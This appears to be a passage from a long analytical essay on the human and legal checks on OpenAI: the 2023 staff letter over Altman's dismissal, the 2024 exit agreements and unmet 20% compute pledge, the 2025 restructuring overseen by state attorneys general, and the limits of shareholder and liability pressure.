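The share sale is a simpler explanation. Employees were weeks away from being able to sell shares for cash, and the deal seemed to depend on Altman. Some stakes were very large. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that his was worth about $7 billion at that time, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. OpenAI had become far more valuable since 2023.

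Money must have mattered, but it is hard to say how much. If it was the only motive, people with more to gain should have been more likely to sign. No one has published figures that match signatures to shareholdings, and because 97% of the workforce signed, there are few non-signers to compare with the signers.

Money also doesn't fully explain the letter. A purely selfish employee would have wanted it to succeed, but she would have received her money whether or not she signed. The share sale can explain why so many people wanted Altman back, but their decision to sign a threat also depended on how little they risked by signing and on the pressure of the growing list of names.

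Money also would not have made everyone willing to leave. The employees' OpenAI shares would have lost much of their value if most of the staff had left, and the terms of Microsoft's offer were unclear. An employee who cared only about her shares therefore had good reason to threaten to quit but less reason to do it. The directors may have seen this. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that on Monday the directors were prepared to test whether people would really leave.

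### Signing for a leader they distrusted

Hardin's account suggests that people in a crisis will rally to whatever they already coordinate on, which may be a leader instead of a charter. Three witnesses in Musk's lawsuit described choices that fit this prediction. All three supported Altman's return despite doubts about him or the company's direction.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the request of other directors, he had prepared a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that he signed the letter anyway to try to keep the company from being destroyed. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports this testimony and Altman's denial that he is dishonest.

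Murati also distrusted Altman. She testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and Sutskever said the two of them had discussed removing him "for a long time". But she wanted him to remain chief executive in November 2023 because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The board had picked her to replace him, so once she signed the letter and backed his return, employees who sided with the board had nobody inside the company to rally around.

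Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared that employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She believed OpenAI was most likely to hold together if Altman returned, according to the news site Sarkariforms. In effect, Microsoft's offer had changed what the board could achieve by refusing to bring Altman back, because if the staff all moved, they would build the same kind of AI for a company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission.

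People who would have preferred another outcome may thus have chosen Altman because they expected everyone else to. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's 2025 book about OpenAI, likewise describes shifting alliances behind his dismissal and return.

These are three people's recollections, given more than two years later in a lawsuit. Sutskever and Murati have since founded their own AI companies, and Sutskever's explanation lets him avoid saying that pressure or money changed his mind. The case for coordination is still stronger than a show of unity alone would make it, because the best evidence for distinguishing coordination from loyalty comes from people who had reasons to oppose Altman.

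Some evidence from before the crisis also suggests that the staff were used to following management rather than the board. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. But if she is right, the staff had launched the company's most important product on management's instructions without the board's involvement, and few of them would have had reason to think the directors were in charge.

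The speed of the signing also fits this reading, but only loosely. Roughly three-quarters of those who hadn't signed by Monday morning signed by evening, and about two-thirds of the rest signed by the end of the day. The growing list could have encouraged others to sign, but the same pattern could have come from people in San Francisco waking up and reading their messages.

### The accusation the board never made

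The board may have lost because it didn't tell the staff what Altman had done wrong. In Weingast's theory, people need a clear violation to coordinate on. The board said Altman was "not consistently candid", but not which statement was false or why it mattered. His firing, by contrast, was a public event that the staff could rally against.

Later testimony suggests that more specific accusations existed. Murati testified that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced 11 days before the dismissal. He asked Schizer to assume it was true, and Schizer replied that a nonprofit board with OpenAI's mission could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

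A skipped safety review is much easier to recognise than a lack of candour. But it would breach a safety commitment, rather than just an internal rule, only if OpenAI had publicly promised the review. The directors also may not have seen it as their main reason for acting. Toner testified that they had talked of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

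Accounts also differ on how much the dispute was about safety. In November 2023, people with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that Altman had clashed with directors over how quickly to develop AI and how to limit its harms. WilmerHale concluded that his dismissal arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reported that Bret Taylor, by then the chairman, also spoke of a "breakdown in trust".

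WilmerHale had far more documents than the reporters did, but it worked for a board that existed because the staff had won, and OpenAI has published only a summary of its findings. Toner's explanation may reconcile the accounts. She wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" (quoted in Public Citizen's letter to California's Attorney General). A board that cannot trust what the chief executive tells it cannot check whether the company's products are safe, even if it has no complaint about a particular product. She and McCauley told WilmerHale that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) reported.

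But the insiders who knew most about Altman's conduct also supported his return. Sutskever had written the case against him, and Murati had seen much of the conduct herself. Since the evidence did not keep them on the board's side, it might not have persuaded people who knew Altman less well and had shares to sell.

But the two of them knew these things privately. Each had to guess what 700 colleagues would do, and those colleagues had heard only one vague phrase. If the board had published a specific, well-documented accusation on Friday, Murati might have expected more people to side with it and been more willing to do so herself. Nobody can tell how many would have sided with the board. The jury in Musk's case did not settle the underlying facts, because it found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late.

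### The threat and what it was for

The staff's threat worked without anyone having to carry it out. The directors had the law on their side and were somewhat willing to let staff leave. After Altman's dismissal they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about the idea. But the directors controlled only the legal entity, not the people who made it valuable. Within two days of the letter they had agreed to a deal.

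It isn't possible to say how much of this the staff achieved alone. Microsoft and the venture investors were pressing for Altman's return before the letter appeared, and the staff could not have made the same threat without Microsoft's offer. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, argues that the board lost its seats for trying to do its job and that the nonprofit had become the junior partner. The events fit that description, but they also fit the view that a badly prepared dismissal would have failed at almost any company whose staff could leave together.

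The letter is good evidence that an AI company's employees can coordinate within days and that a credible threat to leave can defeat those who formally control it, but not that employees would do the same for a safety commitment. In November 2023 the staff's financial interests, their fear of collapse and the wishes of the largest investor all favoured Altman's return. When a company breaks a safety commitment to release a product sooner, the staff's financial interests and the largest investor's wishes may favour the company.

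An employee's shares could make a large difference to her belief threshold. Suppose an event harms her by 5 points before she counts her shares. Joining a challenge loses her 1 point, and failure loses her only 1 more because she has a safe job elsewhere. If the event also cuts the value of her shares by 3 points, as the dismissal threatened to do, she should join if she thinks the chance that enough others will join is above 2/9, or 0.22. If the event instead raises their value by 3 points, as an early release might, the threshold is 2/3, or 0.67, with everything else unchanged.

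No one asked the staff in November 2023 to defend a particular safety commitment, so their silence about one proves little. Some might have defended one if asked. Campbell signed the letter because she cared about safety, and she became concerned when the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. Her signature helped to remove the old board, but she was trying to protect the mission.

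## OpenAI in May 2024: exit agreements and the compute pledge

Six months after the letter, OpenAI's staff had a chance to defend a safety commitment. Within five days in May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' shares if they criticised the company, and that it had refused its main long-term safety team most of the computing power it had publicly promised. OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week. It had already dissolved the safety team, so the team got nothing, and nobody held the company accountable for the pledge.

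### The exit agreements

OpenAI paid its employees largely in equity, which vests after a waiting period. Vested equity normally belongs to the employee for good, like salary already paid. Because OpenAI was private, employees could usually turn their equity into cash only at tender offers, which were occasional sales that the company arranged.

On 17 May, Piper (2024) revealed in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Admitting that the agreement existed would also break it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign and believed he had given up a huge sum.

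An employee who criticised OpenAI could lose her equity even if the criticism worked, so the loss belongs in c, the cost of challenging, in the formula for the belief threshold, and not just in the penalty for a failed challenge. If a breach harms her by 10 points and c is normally 2, the threat of losing equity worth 12 raises c to 14, which is more than she could recover by succeeding. She should then keep quiet even if she is certain that all her colleagues would join her.

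Secrecy made coordination even harder. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argues that OpenAI kept most people, including many current employees, from realising that it was silencing former ones. Each employee faced the agreement alone when leaving. In two cases Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, and when one of the employees asked for another week, a representative insisted on the deadline. When another former employee declined to sign and sought a lawyer, OpenAI told him that he could not sell his equity at future tender offers unless he signed.

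Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known its exit documents contained the threat. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published the documents. Kwon had signed a letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release if she wanted to keep her equity. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the equity. Those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel the equity or stop people from selling it. A chief executive may sign papers he hasn't read closely, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about these powers. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later told a court that Altman had "directly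 lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices.

The news caused a "firestorm" inside OpenAI, according to Vox's sources. Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting on 22 May (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson*, 2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. The exceptions were those to whom OpenAI had made the same promise.

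CNBC, which saw the message, reported that OpenAI would also stop enforcing non-solicitation terms. These terms usually restrict former employees from recruiting their old colleagues, so dropping them makes it a little easier for staff to leave together.

OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell and that the company didn't expect this to change, but didn't promise that they would stay eligible.

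### The pledge of 20%

OpenAI made its compute pledge on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute means the chips and processing time needed to train and run AI models.

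The team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published on 21 May. Its share in the company's quarterly budget was much smaller, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati took part in the decisions. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both, so the exit agreements also made it harder to find out whether OpenAI had kept its compute pledge.

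Five of the sources said the compute shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, though another said the team had been short from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after that fight, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. By getting Altman reinstated in November, the staff may have weakened the team that most needed the pledge.

Leike had first announced his departure with the words "I resigned". On Friday 17 May, the day of Vox's first article, he explained his decision in a series of posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Goldman (2024) reports that he ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the culture. He did not mention the 20% or ask them to do anything specific. An employee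 who agreed with Leike would still not have known what her colleagues were about to do, because his posts, unlike the November letter, contained no threat and no demand that staff could all recognise.

OpenAI dissolved the team at the same time and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep improving its safety work, with an emphasis on testing the models it was developing.

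### What the 20% meant

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to count the 20%, and gave several possible readings. The table shows how much compute safety research should have received each year under three of these readings, on a scale where all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 equals 100.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
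| 20% in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% in every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Very little at first, most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that means 1 or 2 points out of the 100, OpenAI was far behind an even schedule but on track for a schedule that left most of the compute until the end. The fourth year runs until July 2027, so under the interpretation most favorable to OpenAI, nobody could prove a breach even in late 2026.

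The pledge also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows, because it covers only compute secured by July 2023. If total compute increases tenfold, a fifth of the old amount is 2% of the new one. Many people who heard "20%" probably thought it meant a fifth of OpenAI's compute at any given time.

In July 2024 five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He also claimed that the promise had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. He didn't say in the letter how much compute OpenAI had allocated so far.

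The 2023 announcement partly supports this reading, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described work on the safety of current models as additional. If work on ChatGPT's everyday safety counts towards the 20%, the pledge is much easier to keep.

OpenAI had reinterpreted the pledge without admitting a breach or revising the text. Lech Wałęsa kept disputed powers in Poland in much the same way, through readings that enough people went along with. The senators could ask questions, but no law required OpenAI to allocate the compute, and the people with the best reason to contest its answer were leaving. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in August that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left.

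### Why staff won on equity and not on compute

The exit agreements met most of the conditions under which employees can punish a company. Everyone with equity would leave some day, so the clause about losing it threatened salespeople and engineers as much as safety researchers, including people with no opinion about AI risk. The documents stated the threat explicitly, so nobody had to interpret it. Once Vox published the story, employees knew that their colleagues had read it too.

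The compute shortage directly hurt the Superalignment team's members, who numbered about 25, or 3% of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees the previous November. Other employees couldn't see the team's budget, and some may have gained when its requests for compute were refused, because the chips were then available for their own projects. This is close to divide and conquer, even if nobody at OpenAI planned it.

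The team also had little power to punish OpenAI. Its members could resign, but the company had been refusing them chips for months, and each resignation left fewer people asking for any. Leike and Sutskever were prominent enough to embarrass OpenAI by leaving, but their departures also relieved it of the internal pressure to keep the pledge.

Staff were angry about the exit agreements and asked questions at a meeting, but no one has reported that they threatened to quit. Nearly all of them had made that threat together six months earlier, so Altman and his colleagues may have taken the possibility seriously without hearing it again.

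OpenAI may also have given way on the exit agreements because it had less to lose there. If it had never cancelled anyone's equity, dropping the clause lost it no money, only the silence of former employees. Setting aside a fifth of its 2023 compute to keep the pledge would have taken chips away from products that were growing quickly. This must explain part of why the outcomes differed, but the two cases can't show how much, because the grievance that was easier to organise around was also the one OpenAI lost less by settling.

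The timing suggests that OpenAI would not have conceded without public exposure, although having little to lose helps to explain why it conceded so much. It could have removed the clause with as little loss in 2019, or in April 2024 when Kwon's team noticed it. Yet its representatives were still warning departing employees that spring that refusing to sign could affect their equity. The concessions also grew as more information became public. On 17 May a spokesperson said only that OpenAI had never cancelled equity and would not do so. Altman apologised the next day, and OpenAI released former staff from their promises after the documents were public.

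The employees' share of that pressure is harder to determine because OpenAI was also facing bad press and possible legal trouble. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The compute pledge also had an easy remedy. OpenAI could have published its method for counting the 20% and the amount allocated so far, without reallocating any chips. Nobody obtained even that, although a truthful figure might have been embarrassing and so not easy to publish. A better test would be a demand that was hard to meet and that nearly all the staff shared. The November letter comes closest, because the directors gave in even though most of them lost their seats by doing so.

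### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies tried to make it safer to speak. AIWI, which documents whistleblower cases at AI companies, traces the group to one man's public statement, which started the others talking. In their open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies to:

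- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop using vested equity to punish it;
- provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

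The list of names shows why they asked. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to give his name. Seven months earlier, more than 700 OpenAI employees had signed a letter threatening to quit. Some of the difference must be due to how many people agreed with each letter, but people also risk far less when they sign alongside nearly all of their colleagues.

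The requests would make it easier to challenge a company, and one of them might also help people coordinate. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, suggests that an independent organisation could announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns about a company. Each worried employee would then learn that others were worried too. As an example of a bad reporting process, he describes a hotline to one director who can identify the caller.

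The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower law was too narrow, because it protects people who report illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated. It was unclear whether OpenAI's staff could speak freely even about illegal acts. In July 2024 whistleblowers alleged that the company had illegally barred employees from airing safety risks. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether the company had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new agreements (Grassley, 2024).

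California's SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting staff who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. But the law protects only staff who handle such risks, and it doesn't cover warnings to the public or journalists, so the signatories' last request remains unmet. From 2027 the Attorney General's anonymised summaries may do a little of what Saunders had in mind, though yearly totals would reveal problems slowly.

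These protections depend on state laws remaining in force. A coalition of whistleblower and accountability groups opposed federal preemption of state AI laws, partly because of the danger to whistleblowers, in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025). Companies can also offer their own protections. OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy in January that covers concerns about AI safety, the law and company rules, but the company can revise it again.

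Even if SB 53 had been in force, a researcher on Leike's team would probably have had little to report under it. Giving a safety team 2% of a company's compute when the team expected 20% is not in itself a catastrophic danger, and it would violate the statute only if the company had written the pledge into its safety framework.

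## Investors and OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

In November 2023 OpenAI's investors could pressure its board but had no right to remove it. They had more influence over the terms of any new investment, and in 2024 and 2025 they made billions of dollars conditional on a restructuring that would loosen OpenAI's limits on private profit. The restructuring removed the limit on their returns, but the nonprofit kept part of its control, largely because the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have sued to stop the deal.

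### The limits of 2019

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, it put the nonprofit's board in control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would decide what to do with it. Not For Private Gain noted in its open letter that Altman had described most of these safeguards to Congress in May 2023 and had said they kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

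OpenAI also capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. If a first-round stake of $10 million came to be worth $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. Hu and Cai (2024) reported in *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* that OpenAI said the cap was meant to balance commercial aims with safety. An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from a further, riskier release, but until then she wants growth as much as any other investor, so the cap would restrain her only after an enormous success.

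These limits mattered for safety because they determined who could overrule OpenAI's managers and on whose behalf, though none of them required a particular test or pause. OpenAI treated the restructuring as a change it was free to make, while its critics argued that the nonprofit's founding documents forbade it.

### Money with a deadline

Investors attached conditions to two large investments in OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* (2024) attributes the terms of the October 2024 round to unnamed sources, but Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) also reported that investors could ask for their money back. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, published the terms of its investment in *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025).

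| | October 2024 round | SoftBank's deal of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $6.6 billion | Up to $40 billion |
| What OpenAI had to do | End the nonprofit board's control and remove the cap | Change how it divides profits |
| Deadline | Two years | End of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances |
| If it missed the deadline | Investors could reclaim their money or renegotiate the valuation | Total falls to $20 billion |

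SoftBank planned to pass on up to $10 billion of the $40 billion to other investors, so its own share would have fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could then look for other investors to make up the difference.

The threat in the 2024 round was serious. OpenAI was losing more than $5 billion a year and at that rate would have spent the $6.6 billion in about 16 months. If the investors had asked for their money back after two years, OpenAI would have had to raise new money to repay them. Employees also had an interest in the round, because the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told them it would let the company buy back some of their shares.

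These investors had avoided the problems that make a safety commitment hard to enforce. Their written contract set out what OpenAI must do, by when, and what they could do if it failed. They could go to court without having to guess whether enough other people would join a protest. But OpenAI tried to limit their outside options by asking investors not to fund five rivals, reportedly including Musk's xAI, according to Intelligize's *5 Questions Raised by OpenAI's For-Profit Shift*.

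OpenAI (2024) announced on 27 December that it planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The corporation would issue ordinary shares and run OpenAI's business, while the nonprofit would hold some of the shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI said that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale of funding it now required.

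### The people who objected

Former staff objected within a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, warned of "red flags" in the plan and worried that it would let the company become a normal one. Jan Leike, who had resigned over safety that May, also criticised the plan. Neither had the power to stop it, and because both had already resigned, they could no longer put pressure on the company by threatening to leave.

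The open letter of April 2025 was better designed because it was addressed to people with such power. Legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control. The signatories pointed out that the plan would also change who could go to court. The attorneys general could enforce the directors' duty to the public under the existing structure. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders could sue the directors for striking the wrong balance between profit and purpose, and shareholders have a strong financial reason to want more profit.

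The attorneys general had this power because OpenAI was a charity. A charity's beneficiaries often can't defend their own interests, so the state does it for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general can therefore act for outsiders who have nothing to withdraw from the company.

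Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review of the restructuring on 9 October 2024, a week after the funding round closed and six months before the open letter. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the chairman, wrote that the board decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. Jennings's office says that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Each side had reasons to give this account, since OpenAI wanted the attorneys general's approval and elected officials like to claim results. But the accounts agree, and nobody else involved could have blocked the restructuring on the public's behalf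 without first winning a lawsuit.

OpenAI kept the rest of the plan. In the same announcement, Altman told employees that the capped-profit structure would give way to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". SoftBank had made this change a condition. Its published terms required OpenAI only to carry out a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall", meaning a change in who gets paid what and in which order, and did not mention nonprofit control. OpenAI could therefore satisfy the attorneys general by keeping nonprofit control and still meet SoftBank's condition. It isn't clear whether SoftBank and OpenAI wrote the condition narrowly because they foresaw the officials' objections.

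SoftBank's deadline was meant to hurry OpenAI, but it also gave more leverage to the attorneys general, who could delay the company. A company with no deadline can wait out a regulator, but OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion of committed money if a dispute ran past the end of the year. If its lawyers thought a court fight had an even chance of lasting that long, the expected cost would be up to $10 billion, before legal fees or the chance of losing. OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta on 15 May to defend the new plan, and Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* concludes from the letter that the company feared anything that would slow its fundraising.

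Investors did not punish OpenAI for keeping the nonprofit in control. In August 2025 it raised $8.3 billion. So many investors wanted to take part that early backers were reportedly annoyed at having to make room for new ones (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed*). Investors in the October 2024 round had reportedly insisted on an end to nonprofit control, but they evidently settled for less, since the restructuring closed a year before their deadline with that control still partly in place. The simplest explanation is that they cared about control mainly because it threatened their returns, and cared less once the cap on those returns was being removed. But OpenAI was also growing so fast that investors might have accepted almost any structure.

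### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The table is adapted from the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 structure | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Over the whole business | None | Appoints directors, approves safety decisions |
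| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the cap | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

OpenAI signed its agreement with Bonta's office the day before. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend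 its meetings. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or a change of control. A court in San Francisco will settle disputes.

OpenAI can change its safety framework on its own, but not this agreement, which neither party can end without the other's written consent. Jennings obtained similar commitments. In this respect, OpenAI's position is a little closer to that of the English kings after 1689.

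The protection has gaps. The 21-day rule gives the attorney general a warning and time to act, but no veto. The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board can give up. Some of the safety committee's powers are set out in documents that OpenAI hasn't published. At first, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to check.

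Shareholders can now remove directors of the company by a two-thirds vote, which they could not do in November 2023, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The nonprofit would also appoint the replacements. Not For Private Gain still objects that shareholders could use this vote against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. It also warns that the nonprofit's right to extra shares, which depends on a tenfold rise in value within 15 years, gives the nonprofit itself a reason to favour speed.

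Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The old board did try to use its authority when it dismissed Altman, but the staff and investors defeated it. The new safety committee has a stronger legal position than that board because a state official can demand that its members do their duty. But it would still need engineers to carry out an order to halt a release.

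### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, filed a private lawsuit in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove them from their posts, reverse the restructuring and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

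In May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reported that his lawyer promised an appeal. An antitrust claim about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money was still unresolved, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

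The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found that he had known of the conduct he was suing over by 2021. He had testified that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from seeing it stolen. A donor who didn't own a competitor would face the same difficulty. Lawsuits, like Hardin's conventions, are weak against gradual change. Someone who sues early may have no clear violation to point to, and waiting for one may take them past the time limit.

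Because OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object to the restructuring, they could set conditions before it happened, without having to prove a past wrong. They had less success preserving the limits on profit and AGI. The nonprofit lost its right to profits above the cap and its special authority over AGI. It received extra shares in return, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to tell whether they are worth more or less than what it gave up.

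### Shareholders who vote

Investors in public companies can also object through shareholder proposals. In the United States, a shareholder with a modest holding can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Shareholders of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have used such proposals to ask for reports on AI, for example on misinformation or the use of personal data. Boards usually oppose these proposals, and most are advisory, so a board may ignore one even if a majority votes for it. Reporting on risks also falls far short of enforcing a promise.

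At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold special shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a slight majority at Alphabet. No proposal can pass at either company if its founders oppose it. Their votes also make other shareholders look less concerned than they are. The table shows, with illustrative figures, what 15% reported support would mean if the founders voted all their shares against a proposal.

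| Founders' share of the votes cast | Reported support | Support among all other votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 15% | 30% |
| 60% | 15% | 37.5% |

Microsoft and Amazon have no such shares, so votes there reflect investors' opinions more directly. At Meta, a proposal that every outside shareholder supported might still lose by 60% to 40%, which could embarrass the company but not restrain it.

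Founders' control matters more because large investment funds have a better reason than founders to care about harm to outsiders. Suppose an early release would raise an AI company's value by $10 billion but carries a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to other businesses, an expected loss of $50 billion. A fund that owns 5% of every company would gain $500 million from the release and lose $2.5 billion on average, so self-interest should lead it to oppose the release. Self-interest should lead a founder whose wealth is all in the AI company to support it, and special shares give the founder the decision.

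This argument holds only if the fund believes the estimate of the risk. Even then, its managers may earn more by beating rival funds this quarter than by preventing a disaster that would hurt every fund equally.

### Liability and a public listing

If courts made AI companies pay for the damage they cause, even investors who owned only one company's shares would have a reason to value safety. For a company valued at $800 billion, the same early release might be worth $10 billion but have a 5% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected bill would be $25 billion, so shareholders who had to pay it would want the company to wait.

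Liability can make investors care about harms that a company could afford to pay for, but it gives them too little reason to prevent the catastrophes that safety commitments often concern. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If the release carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage, the public's expected loss is $50 billion, but the shareholders' is only 1% of $810 billion, or $8.1 billion, so they would still gain by releasing the model. Damage on that scale might also leave no working court in which to sue.

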